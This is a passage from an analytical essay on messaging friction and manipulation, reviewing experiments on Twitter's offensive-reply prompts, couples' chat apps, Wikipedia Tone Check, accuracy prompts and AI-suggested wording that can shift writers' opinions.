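A language model scored English-language replies for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. If a reply reached a preset threshold, pressing Reply brought up a prompt instead of posting it. Nobody saw more than two prompts a day. Before the test began, the researchers had five people rate each of 1,929 replies that met the criteria. A majority of raters judged 95 per cent of these replies toxic, so few prompts would have interrupted a harmless reply.

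The notice showed the reply and asked whether the sender wanted to review it. When Twitter launched the feature that May, it read "Want to review this before Tweeting?", according to WHYY's *Want to send a mean tweet?*. The sender could press Tweet, Edit or Delete, so going ahead took one extra tap. The experiment covered 219,052 users who wrote at least one qualifying reply. Half saw the notice each time they wrote one, up to the daily limit, and the other half never saw it.

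Users posted 69 per cent of the prompted replies as written, revised 22 per cent and cancelled 9 per cent. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals and found that 37 were milder, usually because the sender had removed a swear word or an insult, 60 were as offensive as before and 3 were harsher. Among the 60, some senders had put asterisks in a swear word or swapped one insult for another, and 23 had changed nothing of substance. So for every 100 prompts, senders cancelled 9 replies, softened about 8 and posted about 83 that were at least as offensive as the first draft.

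Over the six weeks, users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4 per cent fewer than the control group's 6.20. In groups this large, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The total number of replies did not fall.

The prompts also seem to have affected what people wrote later. Compared with the control group, 4.3 per cent fewer prompted users wrote a second qualifying reply, and 12.9 per cent fewer wrote a fifth. Other people's responses to prompted users' flagged tweets were also slightly less likely to be offensive, at 2.9 per cent compared with 3.1 per cent in the control group.

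Users cancelled 11 per cent of replies the first time they saw the notice, and a smaller share each time after that. People who often wrote offensive replies and people who rarely did reacted to their first notice in much the same way.

### Why the company's figures were larger

In 2022, Twitter announced that, when prompted, English-speaking users in the United States changed or deleted their replies over 30 per cent of the time, and Portuguese-speaking users in Brazil around 47 per cent. The American figure is close to the 31 per cent in the experiment who pressed Edit or Delete. It measures how people responded to the notice, so it includes those who only added asterisks. The 6.4 per cent figure comes from comparing all the offensive replies sent by two groups, including many that never triggered a notice.

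A rough calculation from the published counts reconciles the two figures. Per hundred users, the control group sent about 620 offensive replies. The prompted group saw only about 194 notices per hundred users, partly because of the daily limit, and edited or cancelled about 60 of the replies that triggered them. Of those 60, they cancelled only about 17 and edited about 14 into something that independent raters no longer found offensive. They also drafted about 12 fewer replies that qualified for a notice. Together that makes about 43 fewer offensive replies, close to the 40 that the experiment found.

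The neighbourhood network Nextdoor also confused the share of people who edit with the drop in negative comments when it introduced a similar prompt, the Kindness Reminder. Nextdoor reported in *Announcing Our New Feature to Promote Kindness in Neighborhoods* (2019) that one in five people who saw the reminder edited their comment, "resulting in 20% fewer negative comments". That would be true only if every edit had turned a negative comment into an acceptable one, but on Twitter only about a third of edits did so.

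Twitter extended its prompt to Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish in 2022. Paul Lee, a product manager, said at the time that the company planned to rely less on measures applied to everyone and more on settings that let people avoid offensive content. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and later renamed it X. It is unclear whether X still shows the prompt.

### A prompt for couples

Twitter's users were often arguing with strangers, whereas Ana is writing to her brother. SpeakSoftly, the research chat app for couples, comes closer to her situation. When it intercepts an aggressive message, only the writer sees the pop-up, and pressing skip sends the original at once. The app has no button that swaps in the suggested wording, because Chan and colleagues wanted users to write the final message themselves. They compared three depths of intervention:

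- The Basic Reminder says only "Verbal aggression detected".
- The Neutral Guide adds a suggested rewording in a flat, factual tone. It follows Nonviolent Communication, a method that teaches people to say what they observed, felt and need, and then make a request, without assigning blame. Users can also ask for an analysis of what each partner seems to feel and need.
- The Empathetic Guide gives the same help in a warm tone, and rewards a revised message with a thumbs-up and points on a private scoreboard.

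Eighteen couples took part, and the statistical analysis covers 31 of the 36 people. In the simulated conflicts, each couple discussed real, moderately serious disagreements for up to 16 minutes at a time, once without help and once with each version. Afterwards they rated their communication on a seven-point scale. The median rating was 5.00 without help, 5.29 with the Basic Reminder and 5.71 with either guide. Only the two guides did reliably better than no help, and only the Empathetic Guide raised people's ratings of their own self-reflection and empathy.

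These results are people's opinions of their own behaviour, not counts of insults. The participants volunteered to try the app and knew what it was for, and one admitted typing aggressive language on purpose to see what it would suggest. A study of 31 people could also easily miss a small benefit, so the weak result for the Basic Reminder is compatible with Twitter's experiment, where a notice without suggested wording had a small effect that was clearly detectable among 219,052 users.

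Seven couples then used the app in real conflicts over four weeks. They could have any quarrel outside the app if it felt too private. The group was too small for statistical tests. In interviews, several people said the Neutral Guide suited real arguments better because it was shorter. One doubted they would have the patience to read long texts when angry. Others pointed out that couples are unlikely to switch to a separate app mid-argument.

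Many participants welcomed the interruption. One had been about to send a very aggressive message when the pop-up appeared, and was glad it had interrupted the impulse. Another borrowed phrases from the app but never copied its suggestions in full. A third worried that detailed help would make people "lose our own words, thoughts, and personality".

One participant said that the thumbs-ups brought out a competitive streak and a wish to collect more of them. The app's designers, however, wanted people to speak gently out of concern for their partners. Under Gorin's definition, it can be manipulative to lead people to act for a reason other than the one that motivates the influencer, and collecting thumbs-ups is such a reason. But the scoreboard was in plain view, so it would not be manipulative under the hidden-influence account.

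### Later tests on Nextdoor and Wikipedia

A platform can also ask for civility before anyone has written anything. Kim, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*, studied discussion groups that Nextdoor users had set up around popular posts. In some groups, chosen at random, Nextdoor showed each new member a single page with four short guidelines. Because every new member of these groups saw the page, it didn't imply that any one of them had done something wrong.

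The results were mixed. Nextdoor members reported 0.33 per cent of comments to moderators in groups with the guidelines, compared with 0.72 per cent in groups without them. But when students read 2,000 comments from a separate sample of groups, they classed slightly fewer as civil where members had seen the guidelines (54 per cent against 59 per cent), and found no reliable difference in incivility. The guidelines may have prevented a few very nasty comments, too rare to show up among 2,000, or they may have made members less willing to report comments. The statistics also deserve some caution, because Nextdoor randomised whole groups while the researchers compared individual comments, and comments in the same group tend to resemble each other.

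Wikipedia tested an AI pause prompt more recently, though in encyclopedia articles rather than messages. Tone Check asks inexperienced editors to reconsider wording that a model finds promotional or otherwise not neutral. A randomised test began on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias in September 2025, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *[A/B Test] Report on Tone Check leading indicators* covers its first two weeks. Editors published 66.7 per cent of the edits in which the check appeared and 68.3 per cent of comparable edits in the control group, so the check led few people to abandon their edits.

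Other volunteers undid fewer of the edits that had triggered the check, with a fall of 5 per cent on desktop computers and 19 per cent on phones. These early figures rest on only 125 published edits with the check, so they could easily change. Edits were undone least often when people had reworded the text, but people who take advice may be more careful writers anyway. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers planned to turn the check on by default for newcomers to all three Wikipedias in March 2026.

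### Why people change their messages

Whether a pause prompt is manipulative depends partly on why it works. If Ana rewrites her message because the prompt made her think about how Ben would feel, almost no account of manipulation would cover the prompt. But she might instead reword it because she wrongly believes the app will suspend her for sending the original, or because she is embarrassed that software has called her rude. She might also find the extra step tedious and give up.

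Twitter's researchers designed their prompt to make people reflect, and the milder revisions suggest that some did. They also predicted that prompted users would later delete fewer tweets because they would regret fewer. Deletions did not fall, but this is weak evidence against reflection because the experiment could hardly have detected a fall. On average, each prompted user cancelled or softened only about a third of a reply. Even if users would otherwise have deleted all those replies, the difference would have been smaller than the standard error, the usual measure of how much such a comparison varies by chance.

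Other results fit fear of punishment. More than a quarter of the revisions disguised or abbreviated a swear word, which barely helps the reader but might get a reply past a filter. Fear would also explain why the effect weakened with repetition, as people learned that nothing happened when they pressed Tweet. But people also stop noticing any message they have seen several times, so the effect would probably weaken even if the prompt worked by making people reflect.

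SpeakSoftly gives a little evidence against embarrassment as the main reason prompts change what people send. Its prompt, "Verbal aggression detected", labels the writer's behaviour without offering help, and it had no reliable effect. This result may not hold outside couples, since people may care more about looking rude in public.

A tedious extra step can change behaviour. In 2020, Twitter changed its Retweet button to first invite people to add a comment, without judging what they were sharing. Retweets and quote tweets fell by 20 per cent while the change was in place, according to MacRumors' *Twitter Kills Quote Tweet Prompt, Returns Retweet Action to Original Behavior* (2020), and the company withdrew it.

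Tedium is a weaker explanation for the edits in the offensive-reply experiment, because editing took more effort than pressing Tweet. It might explain some of the cancellations, and some users may have learned to avoid wording that triggered the notice.

Twitter compared one notice with no notice at all, which can't separate these explanations. An experiment with several versions of the notice could.

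| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Reflection | The notice works better than a neutral extra tap ("Post this reply?"), and the next day senders still prefer what they changed |
| Fear of punishment | The effect shrinks when the notice adds that posting carries no penalty |
| Embarrassment | With penalties ruled out, a notice that criticises the sender works better than one that describes the effect on the reader, and senders later wish they had posted the original |
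| Tedium | A neutral extra tap works as well as the notice, and when shown at random it stops as many harmless replies as hostile ones |

Several of these explanations may be true, for different people or even for the same person. Celadin (2024) cites a field experiment in which displaying community rules improved behaviour, and other work in which appeals to empathy and warnings about a post's consequences also improved it. The next-day question matters most for the ethics of prompts because it is about whether people are better off by their own judgement, which Thaler and Sunstein require of a nudge.

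### What a high override rate shows

People override an intervention when they dismiss it and go ahead as they first intended. Twitter users overrode 69 per cent of prompts. In the Wikipedia test, editors dismissed at least one check in 57 per cent of the published edits where it appeared. These figures show that the option to go ahead is real, that people can find it, and that most of those who want to use it can resist whatever pressure the notice exerts, but they don't prove that a prompt leaves people free.

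High override rates reveal much less about the people who gave way. Suppose a bank clerk asked every customer withdrawing cash whether their family would approve. Most would take the money anyway. The few who changed their minds might have done so out of shame, and the question would be no more respectful to them just because most customers ignored it. Similarly, if Ana drops her message because she thinks the app might lock her out of the family chat, it doesn't help her that most other people would have pressed send.

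People also override prompts for different reasons. Some mean what they wrote, some know that the software has misread them, and some have stopped reading the notices. Someone who dismisses a fifth notice unread can still send the message, but the notice has not helped them think. To separate these reasons, Wikipedia's developers planned in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* to look at why editors declined to revise, and to count the answer that the check was irrelevant as a sign of a false positive.

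A low override rate is no easier to interpret, because a convincing notice and a frightening one would both produce it. The rate is meaningless when people don't know about the intervention. Ana can't override the disguised delay, for example, because her screen shows "sending" and gives her nothing to dismiss.

To find out whether a prompt respects people's freedom, an operator would need to ask those who changed or dropped their messages whether they knew they could send the original, what they thought would happen if they did, and whether they still agree with the change. The SpeakSoftly interviews come closer to this than Twitter's experiment, which recorded the button users pressed but not their reasons. However, the people interviewed had chosen to use SpeakSoftly, while Twitter's users had not chosen the prompt.

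## Do accuracy prompts remind people or press them?

An accuracy prompt is a message that draws people's attention to whether content is true before they share it. It might ask them to rate the accuracy of a headline or encourage them to check a story first. Unlike Twitter's notice about offensive replies, it usually contains no judgement of what the person is about to post. Researchers have also tried harder to find out why accuracy prompts work. The reason matters because a prompt that reminds people of their own standards is easier to defend than one that makes them afraid of looking dishonest.

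### The inattention account

According to the inattention account, people share false news because they aren't thinking about accuracy, even though they care about it. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein et al., 2021) reports seven studies testing this account. In the first, about 1,000 Americans saw 36 news headlines, half of them false. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would consider sharing it. Those judging accuracy rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones. Those deciding what to share would consider sharing true headlines only 6 points more often than false ones, but headlines that matched their politics 19 points more often than those that didn't.

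One false headline reported that the authorities had arrested more than 500 migrants with suicide vests. Only 16 per cent of the Republicans who judged its accuracy believed it, but 51 per cent of those asked about sharing it said they would consider doing so.

This could mean that people don't care much about truth. Yet when Pennycook and colleagues asked participants how important it was to share only accurate news, the most common answer was "extremely important". In a second survey, 401 people rated accuracy as more important than whether a post was surprising, funny, interesting or in line with their politics. The inattention account explains the mismatch in three steps:

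1. People value accuracy at least as much as the other qualities of a post.
2. Social media draws their attention elsewhere, for example to pleasing their followers, so accuracy often plays no part in the decision.
3. A reminder brings accuracy back to mind, and people apply a standard they already hold.

The supplement to *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* puts this into mathematical form. Cut down to two considerations, the model is:

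U = −a₁β₁F + a₂β₂P

U is the value a person expects from sharing a post, F is how false the post is, and P is how well it suits the person's politics. Each β measures how much the person cares about that consideration, and the matching a is 1 if they have it in mind at that moment and 0 if not. In the simplest version, people share a post whenever U is above zero.

Suppose a post is false and politically welcome, so F and P are both 1, and the reader cares about accuracy at strength 3 and politics at strength 2. If the reader is thinking only about politics, U is 2 and the reader shares the post. If a prompt brings accuracy to mind too, U is 2 − 3 = −1 and the reader doesn't share it, even though the prompt hasn't changed how much the reader cares about accuracy or politics. A reader who cares about accuracy only at strength 1 still shares the post after the prompt, because U falls only from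 2 to 1.

If this account is right, accuracy prompts are the strongest candidate for friction that respects agency. Users apply a standard they already hold, judge for themselves which posts fail it, and can easily ignore the prompt. The notice that warns Ana her message may hurt Ben works as a reminder only if she already wants to spare his feelings. If she wants him to know how angry she is, the operator is using the notice to press its own standard on her. Nearly everyone says they want to share only true things, but many people think a neglectful brother deserves harsh words.

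### Looking honest to a researcher

A sceptic can explain the results of accuracy prompts without assuming that they remind people of a standard they had forgotten. People who have just answered a question about accuracy may guess what the researcher hopes to see, or may not want to look like someone who spreads lies.

Pennycook and colleagues tried to rule out pressure by making the prompt seem unrelated to the main task. In three survey experiments, participants first rated the accuracy of one non-political headline, supposedly to help prepare a different study, and then said how likely they would be to share 20 or 24 other headlines. They were less willing to share false headlines than people who hadn't done the rating, and about as willing to share true ones. In two of the experiments, the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines at least doubled. In the third, some participants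 instead rated how funny a headline was, which had no reliable effect, so the extra task alone doesn't explain the change.

Afterwards, prompted participants didn't rate accuracy as more important than other participants did, and they didn't think their friends cared about it more. This counts against social pressure, which would probably have changed at least one of those answers. The prompt also reduced sharing most for the headlines people found hardest to believe. Pennycook and colleagues take this as evidence that people were applying their own judgement, but people worried about their reputations would also stop sharing those headlines first.

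The paper's estimate of how much inattention matters is more vulnerable to the sceptic's objection. In another survey experiment, some participants had to rate each headline's accuracy immediately before saying whether they would share it. For every 100 false headlines that people were willing to share without this step, those who took it were willing to share only 49. They had rated about 33 of the 49 as accurate and 16 as inaccurate. The researchers therefore attributed 51 per cent of false sharing to inattention, 33 per cent to confusion about what is true, and 16 per cent to a preference for sharing the story anyway. But someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false has an obvious motive not to admit they would share it, so some of the 51 per cent may reflect embarrassment rather than inattention. The researchers also devised this analysis after running the experiment.

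The same group later pooled all 20 accuracy-prompt experiments it had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompts lowered average willingness to share false headlines from about 0.34 to 0.31, or roughly 10 per cent. Willingness to share true headlines didn't reliably change. The gap between the two grew by 72 per cent, but that percentage is large because the gap was only 0.05 to begin with. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* reports an experiment in which accuracy prompts reduced the sharing of false claims about COVID-19 by a similar 9.4 per cent.

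In the pooled experiments, the prompts didn't work reliably better on people who said they placed more value on accuracy. This fits poorly with the inattention account, because a reminder of a standard should have the greatest effect on those who hold it most strongly. A defender could reply that nearly everyone claims to value accuracy, so the survey question can't separate people who are committed to it from those who say so out of politeness. But the first step of the account relies partly on answers to that question, so this reply also weakens the account.

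Interventions other than reminders also work. *Combating misinformation* tested nine interventions on 33,233 Americans, including accuracy prompts, tips on judging sources and corrections of false claims. A wide variety of them helped people tell true headlines from false or misleading ones when judging accuracy or deciding what to share. If correcting people's beliefs and redirecting their attention both help, some people probably share false headlines because they believe them, which a reminder to be accurate cannot fix.

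### Partisan motives

Pennycook and colleagues found that their accuracy prompt had a larger effect on headlines that suited participants' politics. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people shared false stories to help their side, because reminding them about accuracy should then achieve little. Other researchers doubted that the prompts worked on American conservatives at all.

The two camps then designed a study of the question together, an approach called adversarial collaboration. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* pooled 21 studies with 27,828 participants and analysed the data in 70 ways, varying, for example, the definition of a conservative and which participants were excluded. In all 70 analyses, accuracy prompts improved the quality of the news that Republicans or conservatives were willing to share. In half of the analyses, the size of the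 effect reliably depended on people's politics. The prompt that asks people to rate a single headline had a stronger effect on Democrats.

Partisan loyalty may therefore weaken the reminder's effect, but it doesn't eliminate it. This result is based on what people told researchers they would share, and they may behave differently when they think nobody is checking.

### Tests on Facebook and Twitter

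For their seventh study, Pennycook and colleagues tried the prompt on people who didn't know they were taking part in research. They found Twitter users who had shared content from Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy, and followed them from accounts with harmless names such as CookingBot. About 8 per cent followed back, which allowed the accounts to send them private messages. The experiment included 5,379 of these users. Each was due to receive a message on a randomly chosen day. It began "Thanks for following me!" and asked how accurate they thought one non-political headline was.

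Over the next 24 hours, these users shared links to slightly more trustworthy news sites than users who had not yet received the message. The researchers scored sites from 0 to 1, with Fox News at 0.39 and the New York Times at 0.93. The average score rose by 0.007 from a baseline of 0.34. This average includes days when users shared no links, which were counted as no change. On days when users would have posted links, the estimated rise was 4.8 per cent, or about 0.016.

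The researchers had registered several analysis plans in advance, but later decided that none properly handled days when users posted no links. They therefore ran 192 versions of the analysis, and 82 per cent showed a reliable improvement.

The users didn't know about the research, so they can't have been trying to please a researcher. The improvement appeared only in retweets without comment, not in anything they wrote themselves. The inattention account predicts this, since retweeting takes less thought than writing. If the message had made users feel watched, their own writing would probably have changed too.

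*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) describes much larger tests that delivered prompts as advertisements. A team at Meta randomly assigned 33,043,471 American Facebook users to see either accuracy prompts or ordinary adverts in the same slots. Users in the prompted group saw about three prompts each over three weeks in early 2023. Among users who had shared misinformation during the previous week, those in the prompted group were 2.6 per cent less likely than those in the control group to share any in the hour after the first prompt.

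In absolute terms, 2.13 per cent of these recent sharers posted misinformation in that hour, compared with 2.19 per cent in the control group, or about 6 fewer people in every 10,000. The prompts had no detectable effect on the other 93.5 per cent of users, who had shared no misinformation in the previous week. They also had no detectable effect on recent sharers over the full three weeks, when 72.5 per cent of them in both groups shared misinformation again.

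Most of Meta's adverts were plain reminders. Some offered tips for thinking critically before sharing, and a nine-second video encouraged people to check for accuracy. Another told users that 88 per cent of Americans think it important that the news they read online is accurate. This comes closer to pressing people, because it tells them what others approve of. Meta showed it in a mix of adverts and didn't record who saw which, so the trial can't show whether social approval worked better than a reminder.

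On Twitter, an academic team aimed its adverts at active users who had recently shared low-quality news or other questionable content. Users saw about three prompts a day for at least eight days. Across three experiments with 75,763 people, those assigned to see the prompts shared 3.7 per cent less of this material than the control group. About 60 per cent of those assigned saw a prompt, and their sharing of it fell by an estimated 6.3 per cent. A fourth experiment, on 81,290 less active users who had not recently shared such material, found no effect. When Lin and colleagues pooled all four experiments, the effect was no longer reliable.

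The inattention account can explain the fourth result, because a reminder can't stop people from sharing what they would never have shared. But the findings also give operators a reason to single out people with a poor record and prompt them often. The Twitter team used 50 different adverts so that people wouldn't learn to ignore them. One reminder lets people act on their own standards, but several a day, designed to stay hard to ignore, begin to resemble nagging. People might then change what they share to make the reminders stop.

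A later trial by Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested a 30-second "inoculation" video that teaches viewers to recognise emotionally manipulative language. It ran two advertising campaigns on Twitter with a pool of 967,640 users and found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. However, because of the way Twitter matched adverts to accounts, at most about 7.5 per cent of the intended users could have seen the video. The result is therefore weak evidence about the video, and hardly any evidence about accuracy prompts, which the trial did not test.

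Two of Roozenbeek and colleagues' other points do apply to accuracy prompts. In their data, changing the period they examined from hours to days could make an effect appear, vanish or reverse, so they warn against choosing such periods arbitrarily. The Facebook result depends on a one-hour period. Lin and colleagues can reply that attention soon wanders, so an effect on attention should be brief. Roozenbeek and colleagues also cite research suggesting that most people who share misinformation do so for partisan reasons, and other research that attributes much of this sharing to habit. If so, reminders may help only a small share of the people who spread false news, even if inattention is common among survey participants.

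### When software chooses the moment

Most of these prompts were content-neutral, meaning they appeared regardless of what the person was reading or about to share. An operator could instead show a prompt only when a classifier flags a post as probably false. *From TikTok to Telegram* (Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues, 2026) tested an accuracy prompt of this kind alongside four other interventions, with 1,004 American participants using simulated versions of TikTok, Telegram and X. After each post that the system had identified as false, participants had to rate its accuracy before they could continue.

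Professional fact-checks and lists of warning signs led people to rate false posts as less accurate, and notes from other users had a weaker effect. These benefits disappeared when the system made mistakes on 5 of the 18 posts. Accuracy prompts hadn't reliably improved people's ratings even when the system made no mistakes, so the finding doesn't show that errors make them ineffective. None of the interventions reliably reduced people's willingness to share false posts. But the experiment had only about 33 people in each of its 30 groups, so it could have missed a modest effect.

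How far an accuracy prompt is only a reminder also depends on what triggers it. A prompt shown at random implies nothing about the post on the screen, so it can't wrongly flag that post, but the same question suggests the post is suspect if a classifier triggers it. Suppose Ana is about to share a sound article about preventing falls, and the app asks her whether it is accurate. If she knows the question appears only on suspicious posts, she may feel accused or decide not to send good advice. The operator would then be influencing her through its own mistaken judgement as well as her concern for the truth.

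### A reminder with a concealed purpose

In the 2021 experiment, the researchers messaged Twitter users to ask for an opinion, without expecting an answer. They wanted the question itself to make users think about accuracy. They chose a friendly opening and harmless account names so that the message would seem like an ordinary exchange, and they didn't tell users in it that they were trying to change what users shared next.

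According to the supplement's ethics section, review boards at Yale and MIT waived the need for consent because the risks were minimal and asking for it would have undermined the experiment. The intervention, in the section's words, "does not prescribe any agenda or normative stance to users". Users decided for themselves what was accurate and what to do about it.

This is a good defence of the effect on what people shared. Suppose a colleague sees that Ana is about to miss her train and asks, as if just curious, what time it leaves. She looks at the clock and hurries off. She has acted for a good reason of her own, and if she learned why he asked, she would hardly wish she had missed the train. Similarly, a Twitter user who thinks about accuracy and decides not to share a false story is acting on their own standard. The influence doesn't seem to require concealment either, since Meta's adverts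 carried the company's branding, openly encouraged people to think about accuracy, and still had a small effect.

But the Twitter message did more than remind people. It falsely implied that somebody wanted their opinion, and it hid the fact that researchers had selected them because of the sites they shared. A Breitbart reader who discovered why CookingBot had followed them might reasonably feel that strangers had singled them out for correction. Although the wording didn't prescribe an agenda, the researchers wanted these users to share news from sites that fact-checkers trust.

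The users did not know about the influence and had no easy way to discover it. Whether the message was manipulative on the hidden-influence account therefore depends on whether it exploited a weakness in their attention or compensated for one. On the trickery account, it improved their thinking about news while giving them a false belief about the conversation. So a reminder with a concealed purpose can still remind people while also deceiving them. The deception here was minor and unlikely to do much harm, but it needed a separate justification, which the value of the research could provide.

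An operator that uses accuracy prompts permanently can't rely on that justification. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that platforms could periodically ask users to rate randomly chosen headlines, reminding them of accuracy "in a subtle way that should avoid reactance", the resistance people feel when pushed. The question would be sincere if the platform used the ratings to help identify misinformation, as they also propose. But if the platform hid that the question is also meant to influence what users share, because they might resist it, the prompt would lose much of its claim to be a mere reminder. A reminder is respectful partly because people can know its purpose and still accept it. The platform could add a line under the question: "We also ask because it helps people think about accuracy before they share."

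## What happens when the AI supplies the words or holds the message?

Pause prompts and accuracy prompts let people choose their own words. An AI mediator can also draft an alternative for the sender to approve, or delay the message. Ben might then read something Ana agreed to send but didn't write, or read her own words at a time she didn't choose.

### Suggested wording in political arguments

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested suggested wording on Americans arguing about gun control. In October 2022, the researchers recruited 1,574 people to chat online with someone who disagreed with them. In some randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT. The assistant intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, then one message in every other turn,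 regardless of tone. The sender saw three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one made the original more polite. Senders could edit any version or keep their own. They accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

The benefits went mainly to the partners of people who had the assistant. Partners whose opponent received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without AI, and were 2.5 points more willing to respect people who disagreed with them about guns. The increase in respect was about 6 points in chats long enough for four suggestions. People with the assistant didn't rate their conversations higher, but their respect for opponents rose about as much as their partners' did. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly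 three months later.

Views on gun policy moved no more in these chats than in the others. Argyle and colleagues found this reassuring, and argue that the assistant left people's agency intact because they could refuse its suggestions. But the suggestions never argued for or against gun control, so there was little reason for policy views to move. The suggestions did express respect, and people reported more respect afterwards.

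The effect on partners is harder to judge. Restating someone's point normally shows that you have understood it, which helps them feel heard. Here, GPT-3 could supply the restatement for a sender who had barely read the message, and the article doesn't report whether partners knew this. But since the senders also became more respectful of their opponents, the impression they gave was probably at least partly true.

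People readily accept suggestions from newer models too. In the experiment on group sorting by Huq and colleagues, the AI wrote 45 per cent of messages when its suggestions reflected only the participant's stance, and 37 per cent when they also reflected the group's views. Participants sent 96 per cent of the suggestions they used unchanged. For the suggestions that reflected only the participant's stance, Huq and colleagues instructed the model to reinforce that stance even if it was divisive, and the opinions of different groups then diverged faster than they did without AI. When the suggestions also reflected the group's views, even the messages people wrote themselves became more positive.

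The researchers later replaced the suggestions with a line of advice, always on screen, to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and sound cooperative. The advice had no detectable effect on who talked to whom. Ready-made wording apparently had an effect that a reminder could not produce, though the researchers tested the advice months later, in a separate experiment.

Much of the earlier research concerned smart replies, the short answers that email and messaging apps offer as buttons. As Huq and colleagues report, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) found that smart replies changed people's language and made them trust their conversation partners more, possibly because the suggestions were emotionally warmer. But in 2023, Hohenstein and a larger team found that people may think less of a message if they believe AI wrote it or helped with it. So warm wording seems to help as long as the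 reader credits it to the sender. Because the penalty depends on what the reader suspects, Ben might dismiss an apology that Ana typed herself if he knows that the family chat suggests wording.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant the researchers had configured to favour one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

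*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. Another saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The autocomplete group's opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

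Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. This evidence is weaker because people who refuse every suggestion may differ from others in ways that random assignment doesn't remove.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about one of four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers warned some participants in advance that the suggestions were biased, and told others right after they finished writing. Neither reduced the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American. Most people who saw the suggestions thought them reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

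It isn't clear why writing with the assistant has this effect. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. The assistant's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the AI's suggestions, which would fit the last explanation.

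These findings matter for AI mediators because the right to refuse a suggestion gives senders control only over what goes out under their names. Reading the suggestion may still change what they think, perhaps even if they reject it. So a high override rate shows that people sent their own words, but it doesn't show that the suggestions left them unaffected.

The failed warnings are also a problem for Susser and colleagues' view that once people notice an influence, it becomes just one more thing to weigh. Some participants in the second experiment were told about the slant before they wrote, but the warning didn't reduce the shift in their opinions. In Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, Naaman calls the effect "the subtlest of manipulations". "Manipulation" is a reasonable word for these experiments, since the researchers chose the slant and most participants didn't notice it.

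A related experiment shows how an adopted view can come to feel like one's own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent that was randomly assigned to favour one of two defensible options at each decision. The specialists chose the option it favoured in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's talking points.

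None of this proves that one gentler sentence in a chat would change what Ana thinks of Ben. The writing experiments used deliberately slanted suggestions throughout an essay and measured opinions soon afterwards. *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), a small study of private writing, is closer to her situation. Its 28 participants, nearly all graduate students, described a stressful experience and then read an AI version that recast it more constructively. Most felt less negative afterwards, but they also found the new text less authentic and less their own. The study had no comparison group that wrote without seeing an AI version, so some of the relief may have come from writing the experience down.

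Suppose the app offers Ana the sentence from the silent rewrite, "Mum fell on Tuesday, and I was upset not to hear from you", and she accepts it. She might come to remember the evening as a time she was upset, rather than a time Ben let their mother down. That could spare them both a pointless feud, or it could lead her to drop a fair complaint. *Playing with the dials of belief* raises a similar worry about whole populations. It argues that more soothing AI systems could mute anger about policing, especially in communities whose anger was marked as abusive in earlier training, while leaving anger about taxes largely unchanged. The argument is hypothetical, but an operator that calms everyone in the same way could silence some people's grievances more than others'.

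### Holding a message back

A person who is afraid to speak openly might welcome a mediator that changes both the wording and the timing. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this with 96 Koreans in groups of four (*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, 2026). In each group, three people played senior staff and one played a junior, and they discussed a business decision by text. The researchers gave the junior information that favoured a different option from the seniors', and said that the junior's pay would depend on the seniors' evaluation.

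In half the groups, the junior could send objections privately to an AI, which paraphrased them and posted them as its own opinions. The AI posted only once every eight turns, and it added counterarguments of its own so nobody could tell which objections came from a person. The seniors knew that an AI was taking part, but not that the junior could send objections through it.

Juniors who used the private channel rated how safe it felt to disagree at 3.17 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.25 in discussions without AI, although the researchers had expected the channel to make them feel safer. In the other half of the groups, where the AI only offered its own counterarguments, the average was 4.08. Juniors who used the channel also felt more marginalised and thought they had less influence. There were only about 12 of them, so the exact figures are uncertain.

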